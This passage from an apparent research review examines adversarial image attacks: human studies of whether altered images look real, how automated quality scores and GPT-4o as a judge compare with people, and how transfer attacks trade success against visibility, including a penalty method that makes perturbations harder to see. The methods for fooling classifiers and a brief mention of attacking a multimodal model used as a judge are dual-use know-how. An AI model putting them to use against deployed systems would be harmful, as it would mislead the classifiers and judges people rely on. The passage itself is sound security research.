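SCOOTER's participants were unusually watchful. They were recruited with an advertisement about how good they were at detecting modified images, trained on the kinds of flaw that attacks tend to leave, and ranked on a leaderboard for correct ratings. Half the pictures they rated came from an attack. Someone scrolling past the same pictures without reason for suspicion would presumably notice less. The instructions also discouraged some suspicion by warning that the photographs dated from the early 2000s and might have poor quality or yellowish indoor light. Without that warning, people might have rated real photographs lower, which would have narrowed the gap between real and attacked images.

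The entry tests could also have biased the results, since they admitted only people who could spot edited pictures, but the effect seems small. The cAdv team also let in seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right. Including them changed the average rating from −1.67 to −1.65 for altered images and from 0.92 to 0.89 for real ones.

Whether viewers see the original makes a larger difference. ACA's images resemble their originals only vaguely, so anyone who saw the two together would notice the change at once. When viewers rated the images without the originals, ACA's still looked more real than those of cAdv, DiffAttack and Natural Color Fool. An IAP patch, by contrast, leaves most of the picture untouched, and a careful viewer can compare the changed part with the original. Showing viewers both images is the right choice if the attacker's audience has the original, as someone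 checking for copies might. Showing the altered image alone is a better test for a forged photograph with no known source.

The victim network matters at least as much. In its developers' test, AdvPP fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.5% of images, but it fooled SCOOTER's robust ResNet-50 on 8.1% at what seems to be the same setting. IAP's success rates of over 99% were also measured on networks without adversarial training. SCOOTER's finding that no attack looked real therefore applies to a network that already resists faint changes. None of the six attacks it tested used a small budget against an undefended network, where a change of a few colour levels is often enough and people would have much less to notice.

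### Perturbations that change what people report

All these studies assume that people correctly recognize what a picture shows and only need to notice the alteration. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations also influence what people think a picture shows.

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the researchers relied on transferability. They attacked ten image networks at once, hoping that a perturbation that fooled all of them would also affect people. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations were large, at 32 of 255 levels. They chose this size so that people could notice the noise but would still recognise the object given enough time.

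The 38 participants did not have enough time. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen.
2. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions.
3. Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, to cut short any further visual processing.
4. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

The brief display makes people make mistakes even on normal pictures, so a small influence can show up as a change in accuracy. It also limits the brain's use of feedback between its visual areas, a kind of feedback the ten networks don't have.

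Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would prove little. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped noise has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The table shows how many people were less accurate with the adversarial noise than in each of the other conditions.

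| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with flipped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference between adversarial and flipped noise was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The evidence is weaker when counted by person. 22 of 35 people did worse with the adversarial version, but if flipping the noise made no difference, 22 or more would do so about 9% of the time. Flipped noise is also an imperfect control. The researchers noticed that the attack often disrupts the outlines of objects. Flipped noise no longer lines up with those outlines, so it would disrupt them less. People could therefore do worse with the adversarial version even if neither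 version made a cat look any more like a dog.

Their other test avoids this problem by offering people only wrong answers. A participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog", at a slightly larger size of 40 levels, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Plain damage to the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer. People chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three kinds of picture, a statistically significant difference from chance. The bias was clear in the fastest third of responses and not significant in the slowest third. The bias is better evidence than the drop in accuracy that the perturbations contain something people associate with the target class. It also fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in real photographs.

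The noise in these experiments was large enough to see, so participants could notice the change. The results still show that noticing an alteration is different from being influenced by it. A participant could have seen that a picture was noisy without realising that the noise favoured one answer.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the earlier study's time limit and used much fainter perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither contained one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than two levels out of 255, a quarter of the usual 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10.

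A change of two levels would be unlikely to make anyone in a SCOOTER experiment call a picture modified. It could therefore count as imperceptible there and still affect a forced choice. An attacker who only needs to avoid suspicion can ignore a slight bias in forced choices, but that bias matters if an imperceptible change is defined as one that has no effect on human judgment. Even very faint perturbations can fail to meet that definition.

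Brief viewing also complicates the definition of an adversarial example. Many participants took one altered picture of a spider for a snake. If the correct label is whatever most people say, and most people say "snake", a network that gives the same answer has not made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the original picture's label as correct, assuming that the change is too small to alter what the picture really shows. The SCOOTER definition uses the most common human label but does not specify how long people may look. Under that definition, the same image could count as an adversarial example when people see it for several seconds but not when they see it for a fifteenth of a second.

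## Whether automated measures agree with people

Testing one attack with the SCOOTER procedure costs about £215, mostly in payments to raters, while an automated score costs almost nothing. A score can replace human raters if it ranks images, or at least attacks, as people would. Several teams have compared scores with human judgments of the same images, and their results range from nearly perfect agreement to exactly reversed rankings.

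### Pixel norms and SSIM

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small pixel change guarantees that people still recognise a picture. They asked 399 people to choose which of ten labels matched each small image. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images changed by about the same amount but designed to mislead people as well as the network. The table gives the share of correct answers.

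| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

With the same number of changed pixels, a digit can be readable to nearly everyone or to almost no one. The changes to the photographs were more than three times as large as the usual budget of 8/255 allows by either norm, so those two rows don't show that norms fail at that budget. The test also doesn't detect changes that people notice but that don't make them misname the object.

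Sharif and colleagues made both kinds of altered CIFAR-10 photograph with similar algorithms, but steered one kind towards a high SSIM and the other towards a low one. At a fixed norm, SSIM therefore helped predict whether people would recognise the picture. Cases where it goes wrong are still easy to find. A photograph in which they had swapped two actors' faces had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while a copy with added noise had only 0.87. A slightly transformed picture of a horse had an SSIM of 0.36 with its original.

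### Learned distances

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested whether people could see the changes attacks make to images. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph and its altered version for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and answered "same" or "different". The study collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks, including pixel noise, spatial distortion and recolouring, at three strengths each. People answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, 11% of pairs with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and 39% of pairs with a budget of 8/255.

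For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. This is the best result for any similarity measure in these studies, and it covers kinds of change that pixel norms can't compare on one scale. But the correlation is between averages, and making an attack stronger raises both its LPIPS and its visibility, so some of the 0.94 comes from comparing weak attacks with strong ones. It doesn't show that LPIPS can pick out the more visible of two images made by the same attack at the same strength.

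LPIPS may also be less reliable when the attacker optimises against it. Two of the seven attacks, PPGD and LPA, search for a misleading image within an LPIPS limit. At a limit of 1, people saw a difference in 25% of PPGD pairs and 45% of LPA pairs. PPGD may have stayed further below the limit, which would explain some of the gap. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse the results of learned similarity measures without changing people's judgements.

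An earlier behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), was less favourable to network features. Pixel norms, SSIM and norms computed on network features all failed to match people's judgments of when a difference becomes just noticeable. The pixel 3-norm, which gives large changes more weight than the L2 norm does, came closest but still left a lot of variation unexplained.

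### FID and generated images

The largest comparison of distributional measures with human judgment, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), tested 41 image generators but no attacks. The generators were trained on tiny photographs, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. More than 1,000 participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. A generator was rated more realistic the more often people mistook its images for real ones.

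Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they roughly tied with images from GANs. Yet GANs often had better FID scores. On datasets other than the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between people's error rate and any common score computed on Inception features.

Because FID also rewards variety, the team checked on ImageNet whether a lack of variety explained the mismatch, and it didn't. GigaGAN, a GAN, had a better FID than most diffusion models although its variety within each category was further from that of real photographs. The team also found no sign that people mistake unusual pictures for fake ones. This suggests that people can accept a rare photograph as real, which supports the distinction between realism and probability.

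Inception caused much of the disagreement with people. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influence FID and found that, in portraits, these were mostly outside the face. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely restored the agreement with people. The DINOv2 distance still mixes realism with variety, which led to one exception. When a diffusion model was set to follow its category labels more strictly, its pictures looked more realistic to people but had a worse DINOv2 distance because they were less varied.

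### SCOOTER's ratings against automated scores

Fazlija and colleagues used the same software and DINOv2 features to score the six attacks that their participants had rated. They computed eight measures and combined them by rank, giving the best attack on each measure five points and the worst none. In the table, lower distances and higher TOPIQ scores are better. Only successful images entered the comparison, so the number of images for each attack is its success rate multiplied by 2,966, the number of photographs attacked.

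| Attack | Human rating | Images scored (about) | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | TOPIQ | Combined points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 17 |
| SAE | −1.06 | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 21 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 19 |
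| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 31 |

Natural Color Fool has the highest combined score by ten points, although people found its images the most obviously modified. The Fréchet distance agrees with people even less, ranking the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to the human ratings.

The combined score is also flawed because a higher density always counts as better, even though density is about 1 when two sets have the same distribution. DiffAttack got full points for a density of 6.33, which suggests that its images cluster near the middle of the real set, while SAE got none for a density of 1.07. Ranking by closeness to 1 instead would change the ranks of several attacks, but Natural Color Fool would still come first.

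DINOv2 features may also be poorly suited to evaluating recolouring attacks. Stein and colleagues point out that a network trained on strongly altered copies of images tends to learn features that change little under those alterations. DINOv2's training includes random colour changes, so its features for a red lizard and a green one may be similar.

### The size of the image sets

Some of the reversal probably comes from the size of the image sets rather than from how the images look. The sets range from about 241 images to about 2,735, and the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets. The two smallest sets have the two largest distances in the table, and the largest set has the smallest distance. This explanation is inferred from the published figures and is not a finding of Fazlija and colleagues.

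Multiplying each distance by the number of images gives a rough check on whether sampling error explains the distances. If it explained them entirely, and were equally severe for every attack, the product would be the same for all of them. The product is between about 400,000 and 560,000 for Natural Color Fool, AdvPP, cAdv and SAE, although their distances differ by a factor of almost 13. It is about twice as high for DiffAttack and ACA, so their images may really be further from the photographs.

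Shared content matters as well. Natural Color Fool's set contains altered copies of 92% of the photographs, while AdvPP's contains copies of 8%. The photographs come from nearly 1,000 categories, with about three in each, so 241 pictures must leave most categories out. Suppose that an attack changed nothing and that its "successes" were a random selection from the 2,966 photographs. If the comparison set is all 2,966, the expected squared distance between the two means is proportional to

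1/n − 1/2,966

where n is the number of selected photographs. This is more than 130 times as large for n = 241 as for n = 2,735. The untouched photographs in the smaller set would look much "less natural" than those in the larger one. If Fazlija and colleagues compared each set only with its own originals, most of this effect would cancel.

Results from the kernel distance, which in its usual form has no sample-size bias, support the suspicion. Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators almost identically on large image sets. In SCOOTER the two rankings differ sharply, with AdvPP last by Fréchet distance and second by kernel distance.

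Correcting for set size would not make the scores fully agree with human ratings. Natural Color Fool still scores better on kernel distance than ACA and DiffAttack, which people rated higher. Over the six attacks, the rank correlation with human ratings is 0.43 for kernel distance and 0.37 for TOPIQ, and with so few attacks neither is clearly different from zero. Recomputing the distances on random subsamples of equal size would directly test the effect of set size. Using only photographs on which both attacks succeeded would also remove the difference in content.

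### Agreement on individual images

A measure that fails to rank attacks might still identify the worse images within one attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 full-reference measures for this by correlating each image's score with its average human rating. In the table, a positive correlation means images with better scores also looked more real to people. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the published counts.

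| Attack | Ratings per image | Best measure | TOPIQ | Worst measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.10 | 0.10 | CW-SSIM, −0.16 |
| SAE | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.46 | 0.46 | SSIM, 0.07 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.17 | −0.06 | VIF, −0.09 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.14 | 0.14 | CW-SSIM, 0.04 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.27 | 0.27 | CW-SSIM, 0.01 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.15 | 0.13 | WaDIQaM, 0.03 |

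TOPIQ does best overall, reaching 0.459 for SAE, but no measure works across all six attacks.

Some of these correlations are low partly because the human averages are noisy. Suppose that differences between images account for 20% of the variation in single ratings, and the rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. Even a perfect measure would then correlate at only about 0.55 with averages based on 1.7 ratings per image, compared with about 0.83 for averages based on nine. Natural Color Fool's correlation is also limited because nearly all its images got very low ratings, which left little variation to predict. Neither explanation applies to AdvPP, which had the most ratings per image and a rating near the middle of the scale.

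These figures are compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.94, because the two studies asked people different things. Laidlaw's participants compared an image with its original, as a full-reference measure does, while SCOOTER's participants saw each image alone. A redrawn picture like ACA's can therefore correctly get a low score from a full-reference measure and a good rating from SCOOTER's participants. No-reference scores such as NIQE are the natural ones to test against SCOOTER's ratings, but Fazlija and colleagues did not include any in this comparison.

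People's judgements also depend on the setting. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, workers saw an altered image beside its original for three seconds and picked the altered one as realistic 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In SCOOTER, cAdv had almost the worst rating of the six. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their robust victim network forced the attack to use stronger colours. A measure that agrees with people in one setting may therefore disagree with them in the other.

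### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. Its instructions followed those for the human participants, and it rated each image separately on a scale from −2 to +2. A rating counted as correct if it was above zero for a real photograph or below zero for an altered one.

| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | Correct |
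|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| SAE | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o fails as a detector on AdvPP, where it classified fewer than a third of the images correctly, but it is much better at comparing attacks. It rated AdvPP images higher than people did, and real photographs higher by an even larger margin, so its gap between the two was 1.31 points, compared with 1.11 for people. Across the six attacks, GPT-4o's gaps correlate with the human gaps at 0.97, or 0.93 without AdvPP. These correlations come from the published averages and cover only six attacks, but no other automated score in the study correlates nearly as well with the human gaps.

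Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so its 29.5% is a poor guide to what a newer judge would detect. An attacker could also target any model used as a judge, and M-Attack-V2 has already made a newer OpenAI model describe images incorrectly.

### What each measure is still good for

**Pixel norms and PSNR** can compare different strengths of one attack. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, doubling the L2 limit raised the share of visible changes from 8% to 12%, and doubling it again raised the share to 51%. The L2 norm is of little use for comparing noise with recolouring or a small shift.

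LPIPS is useful for setting comparable limits on different kinds of attack and for constraining an attack's search. At its lowest setting, LPA succeeded 76.5% of the time, and people saw a change in 14% of pairs. An L2 attack that was about as visible, with changes seen in 12% of pairs, succeeded 59.0% of the time. The comparison is only approximate because each attack faced a network trained to resist it. Once an attack has optimised against LPIPS, the result should be checked with a different measure or by human raters.

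Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features suits large, equally sized sets of generated images. For altered photographs, every attack needs to be scored on the same originals, and the kernel distance is safer with only a few hundred images. TOPIQ is the most promising full-reference measure for sorting individual images, but its results for cAdv and AdvPP are too weak to rely on.

GPT-4o or a newer model can screen attacks before anyone pays for a human study. An attack that gets clearly negative ratings from the model is unlikely to pass with people, since all five such attacks in SCOOTER failed by a wide margin. A positive average is much weaker evidence that an attack will pass, because AdvPP had one and people still rated its images more than one point below real photographs.

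## Whether attacks that transfer must be easier to see

A white-box attack can stop as soon as the target network's prediction changes. An attacker without access to the target can't tell when that happens, so they have to compute the example on a surrogate network and perturb the image enough that it will probably fool the target too. One would expect the larger perturbation to be easier to see.

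### Why an unseen model takes more

Suppose each of two networks changes its label for an image once the image has moved one unit in the direction to which that network is most sensitive. These two directions have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with a common direction. If an attacker uses one network as the surrogate, moving the image in the surrogate's direction fools the surrogate after one unit, but the other network only after 1/0.25 = 4 units. Moving it in the common direction fools both networks after 1/0.5 = 2 units.

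In this example, fooling an unseen network takes at least twice the change that a white-box attack needs. But a transfer attack that finds the common direction needs only half the change of one that follows the surrogate. So transfer can require a larger change than white-box success, while better transfer attacks are less visible than worse ones that achieve the same result. The findings of Crawford and colleagues are consistent with this, since the faintest successful attacks mostly exploited quirks of one network.

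Zhao and colleagues sort the methods for finding shared directions into five groups:

- **Gradient stabilisation** averages over the search. The momentum attack MI replaces the gradient in PGD with gᵢ = μ·gᵢ₋₁ + ∇ₓL(xᵢ, y). Directions that persist from step to step add up, and those that keep reversing cancel out.
- **Input augmentation** varies the picture. DI computes each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions gains little.
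- **Feature disruption** changes the goal. The attack maximises the distance between the original and the altered image at a middle layer of the surrogate, where features tend to be less specific to one model. FIA disrupts only the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision.
- **Surrogate refinement** changes the model. RFA, for instance, computes its examples on an adversarially trained network.
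- **Generative modelling** trains a second network that outputs a perturbation for any picture in a single pass. GAPF and CDA belong here.

Running an attack for more steps does not replace these techniques. Zhao and colleagues found that the momentum attacks transferred best within about ten steps, and that further steps could reduce transfer, because the search then fits the surrogate too closely.

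### Twenty-three attacks at one budget

Zhao and colleagues ran 23 transfer attacks, each with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested the adversarial images on four undefended networks and against 11 defences, one of which was Google's commercial image-recognition service. The table shows selected results, with success rates averaged over the four undefended networks from the published figures.

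| Attack | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
| MI | 62.8% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 48 |
| DI | 76.2% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |
| RFA | 75.2% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60 |
| FIA | 86.2% | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 140 |
| GAPF | 92.7% | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.250 | 215 |
| CDA | 94.6% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

The benchmark paper concludes that "stealthiness may be at odds with transferability", since nearly every attack scored worse than PGD on stealthiness. The benchmark makes 120 comparisons with PGD, counting two versions of RFA, over five measures (the fifth is the colour difference ΔE). PGD scores worse in only two, both against RFA on SSIM. RFA makes smooth changes that leave the structure of a picture mostly intact.

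Larger gains in transfer do not always come with larger losses in image quality. DI's success rate is 22 points higher than PGD's, with almost the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. MI gains less than nine points over PGD, and its images look much worse. Its PSNR is close to 24 dB, the value for an image in which every pixel value has changed by 16 levels, so MI uses most of its budget almost everywhere. An attack evidently does not have to push pixel values to the limit to find a direction shared across models.

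Zhao and colleagues also write that imperceptibility correlates negatively with transferability across the attacks. The strength of that correlation depends heavily on how imperceptibility is measured. Over all 25 rows of their results, including PGD, the rank correlation between average success and a worse score is 0.72 for FID, 0.32 for PSNR and 0.16 for LPIPS. With so few rows, only the correlation for FID is clearly different from zero.

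One reason to distrust the FID result is that FID's features come from Inception-V3, which has the same design as one of the four target networks. An attack that transfers to Inception-V3 has to disturb its features, so FID will tend to rise with transfer whether or not anyone can see the change. FID therefore reflects attack success here as well as real flaws in the images. CDA's very high score probably reflects how similar its perturbations are from image to image, since the attacked networks labelled almost all of its images "harp".

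Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples also compared 3,000 pairs of attacked images, choosing the higher-quality image in each pair or answering "similar". They ranked the images from generative attacks lowest, which agrees with most of the scores. The pairs came from only ten photographs, and the students never judged whether an image looked unaltered, so the study ranks the attacks but doesn't show how visible any of them is.

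### What the target does to the cost

Tests against defences show more clearly how visible an attack must be to transfer, because some defences block faint speckle. One adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of the photographs before any attack. It misclassified 22.1% under PGD and less than 23% under MI and DI, so almost nothing transferred. Even CDA raised the error rate to only 26.0%.

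RFA was the exception at 62.0%, using a surrogate trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its changes were unusually large, with the second-lowest PSNR and the second-highest colour difference of all the attacks. It also did slightly worse than PGD against two of the undefended networks. An attacker who expects a robust target thus has to alter the features that robust networks use, which takes larger pixel changes.

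Results from two defences that clean the picture before classifying it show that the kind of change matters too. PGD succeeded 13.1% of the time against the diffusion-based DiffPure, while CDA succeeded 62.0% of the time. Against NRP, a network trained to remove smooth, large-scale perturbations, the rates were 78.9% for PGD and 3.9% for CDA. A perturbation therefore needs a coarser structure to survive DiffPure and a finer one to survive NRP, and no single degree of visibility guarantees transfer.

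### Sweeping the budget

Dai and colleagues object to the fixed budget. At 16/255, they write, a weak attack may look cleaner simply because it achieves less. Their own measurements show the same pattern as the benchmark. They attacked 1,000 images with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged success over it and seven other networks:

| Attack at 16/255 | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | TOPIQ | NIQE | FID |
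|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 0.741 | 8.29 | 41 |
| MI | 42.9% | 26.9 | 0.289 | 0.606 | 13.08 | 60 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 | 0.214 | 0.535 | 7.08 | 112 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 0.440 | 6.75 | 143 |

MDCSMEF averages gradients over points near the current image and shrinks the steps for individual colour values as the search goes on. OPS is the strongest of the seven attacks tested. Among the seven, a more successful attack always has a higher (worse) FID, but OPS scores better than PGD on NIQE.

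To compare the attacks fairly, Dai and colleagues varied the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and drew each attack's success–imperceptibility curve. PGD needs a budget of 16/255 to succeed on 32% of images. The stronger attacks reach the same success rate with much smaller budgets and score better than PGD on imperceptibility. To succeed on about 50% of images, MI needs 22/255 and MDCSMEF only 6/255.

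Arithmetic confirms part of this, because the PSNR is at least 32.6 if no colour value changes by more than 6 levels. MDCSMEF at 6/255 therefore has a higher PSNR than PGD at 16/255, and it also has a higher success rate. The same happens in the two-network example, where the attacker who finds the shared direction needs a shorter step.

The benchmark of Zhao and colleagues offers an independent check, because they repeated their tests at 8/255:

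| Attack and budget | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 36.3% | 33.7 | 0.866 | 0.058 | 15 |
| DI, 8/255 | 62.8% | 33.4 | 0.864 | 0.062 | 36 |
| FIA, 8/255 | 63.1% | 31.9 | 0.833 | 0.086 | 86 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI, 16/255 | 76.2% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |

DI at 8/255 beats PGD at 16/255 on success rate and on every measure except FID, where they nearly tie. If DI's budget were reduced until its success rate matched PGD's 54%, it would probably beat PGD on FID too. It is doubtful that FIA would, since its FID is more than twice PGD's. DI's advantage also depends on the target network. At half PGD's budget, DI fools the convolutional networks more often, but both attacks fool the vision transformer, which has a quite different design, about 21% of the time.

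PGD seems stealthier mostly because the budget is fixed, and Dai and colleagues are right to reject the claim that it is. But they go too far in calling the whole conflict between transfer and imperceptibility an artefact. Better attacks improve the trade-off, but each one still becomes easier to see as its success rises. When DI's budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, its success rises by 13 points and its LPIPS nearly triples.

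Their success rates are averages that include the surrogate, which inflates the results of weak attacks more than those of strong ones and so probably understates the strong attacks' advantage. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its 32% average corresponds to only about 22% on the seven unseen networks. Under the same assumption, an average of 50% corresponds to about 43%, while OPS would still succeed about 96% of the time on the unseen networks.

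Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no human participants. The advantage at equal success is still easier to believe than most rankings by automated score, because it compares similar kinds of pixel noise at very different strengths, where pixel measures are most trustworthy.

### Penalising values at the limit

To reduce the speckle that comes from pushing many colour values to +ε or −ε, Dai and colleagues add a penalty on the largest change. The attacker then minimises

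−J(δ) + λ·‖δ‖∞

where J is the usual loss, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value and λ is the exchange rate between the two. The perturbation must still stay within the budget.

The maximum is awkward to optimise because it depends on only one value at a time. They rewrite it with a second list of numbers, z, whose absolute values may add up to at most λ:

λ·‖δ‖∞ = the largest possible value of z₁δ₁ + z₂δ₂ + …

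For δ = (3, −1) and λ = 2, the best choice puts all the weight on the bigger change, z = (2, 0), and the sum is 6, or 2 × 3. The attack updates δ together with a running version of z, here called v:

1. Compute a direction u exactly as the original attack would, with its momentum or its resized copies.
2. Move δ by α(u − v) and clip it to the budget. The list v acts as a pull back towards the original image.
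3. Add a multiple of the latest perturbation to v, so that values that have moved far feel a stronger pull.
4. If v has grown beyond its total allowance of λ, shrink all its entries by the same amount and set the smallest to zero. The pull then concentrates on the values that have moved most.

The method changes only the update, so it works with existing attacks and needs no additional network. Across the seven attacks, it improved LPIPS by 17.1% and NIQE by 13.7% on average. For MI, LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198 while success rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Success fell only for OPS, by less than half a percentage point. FID improved by 2.5% on average but got worse for PGD.

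The largest change usually stays at ε, even though the penalty applies to it. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values sit at the limit, which would explain why the images score better even though the budget looks fully used. They also checked that the penalty doesn't just have the same effect as a smaller budget. At matching success, MI with the penalty had better scores than plain MI over the whole range of budgets.

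Dai and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images they report results on, so the average gains are probably somewhat too high. A second experiment kept the earlier settings but used a vision transformer as the surrogate. For the three attacks tested, the gains were smaller but still useful to an attacker, at 7.1% on LPIPS and 8.8% on NIQE, compared with about 12% and 13% for the same attacks with the ResNet-50.

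The transformer experiment also included three attacks designed for stealth. At a success rate of about 63%, their LPIPS ranged from 0.156 to 0.320. With the penalty, MDCSMEF scored 0.113 and OPS scored 0.042. Starting from an attack that transfers well seems to matter more than adding a model of human vision to one that doesn't.

### Averaging several attacks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Example Soups*, found another way to improve transfer without making larger changes to the picture. Researchers developing an attack usually run it many times, with slightly different settings or random choices, and keep only the best result. Yang and colleagues instead averaged the colour values at each pixel across ten such versions of each picture, which raised the transfer success of ten existing attacks by up to 13%.

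The average should also have a better PSNR than a typical run whenever the runs disagree, because its mean squared change can never exceed the typical mean squared change of the ten runs. If seven runs raise a colour value by 16 levels and three lower it by 16, the average rises by only 6.4, compared with 16 if all ten raise it. Averaging keeps the part of the change on which the runs agree, and this part is more likely to reflect something that other networks share.

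Yang and colleagues explain the gain by supposing that all ten versions lie in one broad region where the networks err. Their evidence is that the versions have almost the same success rates and losses. With MI, for example, ten settings of the momentum weight gave between 26.3% and 28.1% success on one defended network. But similar success rates and losses don't prove that the versions lie in the same region, and the settings differed very little. The improved transfer is better evidence, because an average of points from unrelated regions would probably lose its effect.

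They call the improvement free, but it is free only if someone has already done the ten runs. The improvement still contradicts the idea that attacks always need a larger pixel change to transfer better.

### Ratings from people and the number of models fooled

In the SCOOTER experiments, Fazlija and colleagues took the images that had fooled their adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ran them through four ordinary networks (another ResNet-50 and three transformers). They then correlated each image's average human rating with the number of these networks it fooled, from none to four. A negative correlation means that images that fooled more networks looked less real.

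| Attack | Images rated | Fooled none of the four | Fooled all four | Rank correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 422 | 92% | 1% | 0.06 |
| cAdv | 893 | 64% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1,839 | 61% | 4% | −0.03 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 42% | 17% | −0.16 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 76% | 3% | −0.06 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 17% | 53% | −0.07 |

All six correlations are close to zero. DiffAttack's differs most clearly from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to −0.10. ACA's interval lies just below zero, and cAdv's just above. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that fooling several models and fooling people are largely independent goals.

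The data don't support a claim that strong. Noise in the average human ratings weakens these correlations, as it did the correlations for the automated scores. With the same assumed noise, a true correlation of −0.27 for DiffAttack would be measured as about −0.16. For SAE, nine in ten images fooled none of the four networks, so there was little variation in transfer for the ratings to correlate with.

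Selection is the more serious problem, because people rated only images that had already fooled a robust network. Suppose an attack changes images by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10 units, and visibility equals the amount plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Across all the images, amount and visibility correlate at 0.82. If the network is fooled only by images changed by more than 8 units, the correlation among those images is 0.28. A strong relationship between the size of a change, its visibility and its transfer could therefore look weak in SCOOTER's data. Rating the failed attempts as well would help settle this.

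None of the six attacks was designed to transfer, either. The correlations show whether images that happen to transfer look worse, not what an attacker loses by aiming for transfer. So Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study on GA-DMI-FSA, an unrestricted variant of a method that won a 2021 attack competition. GA-DMI-FSA computes each example on several surrogates and uses a separate group of networks to determine when the change is large enough.

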